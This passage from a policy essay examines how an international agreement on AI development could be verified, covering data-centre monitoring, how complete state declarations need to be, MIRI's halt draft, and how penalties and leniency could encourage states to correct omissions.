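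According to an article in Lawfare, the United States and China could use cryptographic proofs to check each other's compliance while keeping the data secret. But each state would still choose which data to put in. Harack and colleagues propose placing devices in every known data centre, which would limit that choice but could not cover a data centre that nobody knew about. Daley adds that no protocol can control what an intelligence agency infers by combining permitted data with satellite images and hiring records. Daley proposes testing in advance how much each monitoring method leaks, and giving the inspected state a record of what inspectors collected and kept.

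*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) argues from nuclear experience that good verification avoids planning for the worst case. It concedes that this is hard when the stakes are high, and notes that American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. It also distinguishes two jobs that AI researchers often conflate. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear work inside a state stays civilian, and aims to detect in time the diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon. Under arms control treaties, rivals check each other's compliance with agreed limits, in some cases through very intrusive inspections and in others entirely from a distance.

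Drawing on the IAEA's aim, negotiators could make "complete enough" precise by agreeing on the smallest undeclared AI program that matters, how likely inspectors should be to find it, and how soon they should do so.

Advocates of a halt doubt that missing even one program would be tolerable. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the premise that if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with present methods, catastrophe is the most likely outcome. If so, finding 99 of 100 secret programs may not be enough.

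Yet MIRI's own draft accepts gaps, leaving clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find. Even at the low end of the MIRI researcher's guess, enough chips would escape monitoring to exceed the draft's training limit within days, so the draft cannot depend on finding every chip. It would also ban research that makes training more efficient, and use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find people who continued that research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a project with a few researchers and ordinary hardware might still go unnoticed.

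The disagreement is largely about what a secret program could achieve before anyone found it. Daley's case assumes that neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If so, a missed program would leave the other side unexpectedly some months behind, and an incomplete declaration is still worth having. If a short lead could be decisive, halt advocates are right that a small gap in the declaration might be fatal. But the leading state would then have the most to gain from hiding a program and the least reason to sign. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need enough confidence that the brakes had stopped the other, and the two camps disagree about how much is enough.

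Rapid progress is a problem for all of these positions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run just under Daley's threshold could, in three years, produce a model that would take 27 times as much computation today. Daley accepts that the threshold would need revising, and that reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run. Daley also insists on monitoring during training, because finding a run only after its owner has copied the model gives no warning.

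Panda and McKeon's advice implies tolerating gaps, which makes sense only if states have time to respond to what inspectors eventually find. IFP considers a scenario in which AI capabilities make jumps as large as Claude Mythos's jump in hacking ability every week or even every day. In that scenario, a secret program discovered after three months would be many generations ahead. This is speculative, and IFP notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August. But the possibility is a good reason not to copy the response times of nuclear inspectors.

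A halt would slow progress and so keep inventories accurate for longer, but it needs strong verification from the start. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have fully automated AI research by 2028, before the five years of work that Harack and colleagues have in mind would be finished. Scher and Thiergart reply that, given enough political will, physical access to data centres can often replace technology that is not ready. However, Daley expects rival states to resist that kind of access most.

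The most practical standard would probably require near-complete declarations of large clusters and of each developer's strongest model lineages, where an omission would do the most damage and inspectors have the best chance of finding it. It could allow more gaps among small clusters and weak models. The exception is a small training run that starts from a very strong model, so inspectors would have to track copies of the strongest models even when the later training was minor.

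### Penalties and corrected declarations

Some omissions are inevitable. The MIRI draft gives parties 120 days to register all their covered clusters, but its timetable for finding those with between 16 and 100 H100s extends to two years, so even an honest government would probably be in breach once the 120 days had passed. If the agreement punished late registration as heavily as concealment, officials who discovered a forgotten cluster in the second year would have a reason not to report it.

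The draft requires a party that discovers an illegal training run to report and halt it, but no clause reduces the penalty for a party that does. The treaty makes reporting riskier by presuming that unauthorised development is an attempt to build superhuman AI, which can justify sabotage or an attack. Halting the run should remove the main ground for using force, but the reporting government would have to trust its rivals to agree.

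A lighter penalty for voluntary correction would help only if the state believed that inspectors might find the omission anyway. Suppose the full penalty is 100, the chance of discovery is 40%, and keeping the secret benefits the state by 10. The expected loss from silence is then 40 − 10 = 30, so the state gains by confessing if the reduced penalty is below 30. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, the expected penalty equals the benefit of secrecy, and even a full pardon gives the state no reason to confess.

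Too much leniency would also encourage states to omit things. In the same example, suppose that confession carries no penalty and that half the time the state learns inspectors are close to finding the model before they do. It can then hide the model, confess if it gets a warning, and face the penalty only in the other half of the cases. The expected penalty falls from 40 to 20. To prevent this, the agreement could end the offer of leniency as soon as the assessor asked about the missing item. Iraq would have gained little under such a rule, since its fuller declarations in 1991 mostly followed discoveries by inspectors. A new government that exposes its predecessor's secrets, as Libya's did in 2011, could safely receive more generous terms, because the officials who hid the weapons had not expected to benefit from such terms.

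The conditions for leniency should also depend on what the state left out. Registering a cluster late brings its chips under monitoring, which repairs most of the damage if they have sat idle. But someone may already have used them for an illegal run. By the draft's figures, 100 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in 117 days, well within a two-year grace period, so a pardon for late registration should not cover illegal runs on those chips. Declaring a model late does not undo whatever the developer has already built with it. A state seeking leniency for B could reasonably be required to submit B for testing, hand over the training records and stop using the model until the assessor has finished.

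Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of access to the other side's markets. Closer inspection suits a corrected omission, because one missing entry is a reason to check the others. Suspending market access could be reserved for states that stayed silent until someone else exposed the omission. Any employee who knew about B could expose it by contacting the inspectors, so officials would have a reason to correct the declaration early.
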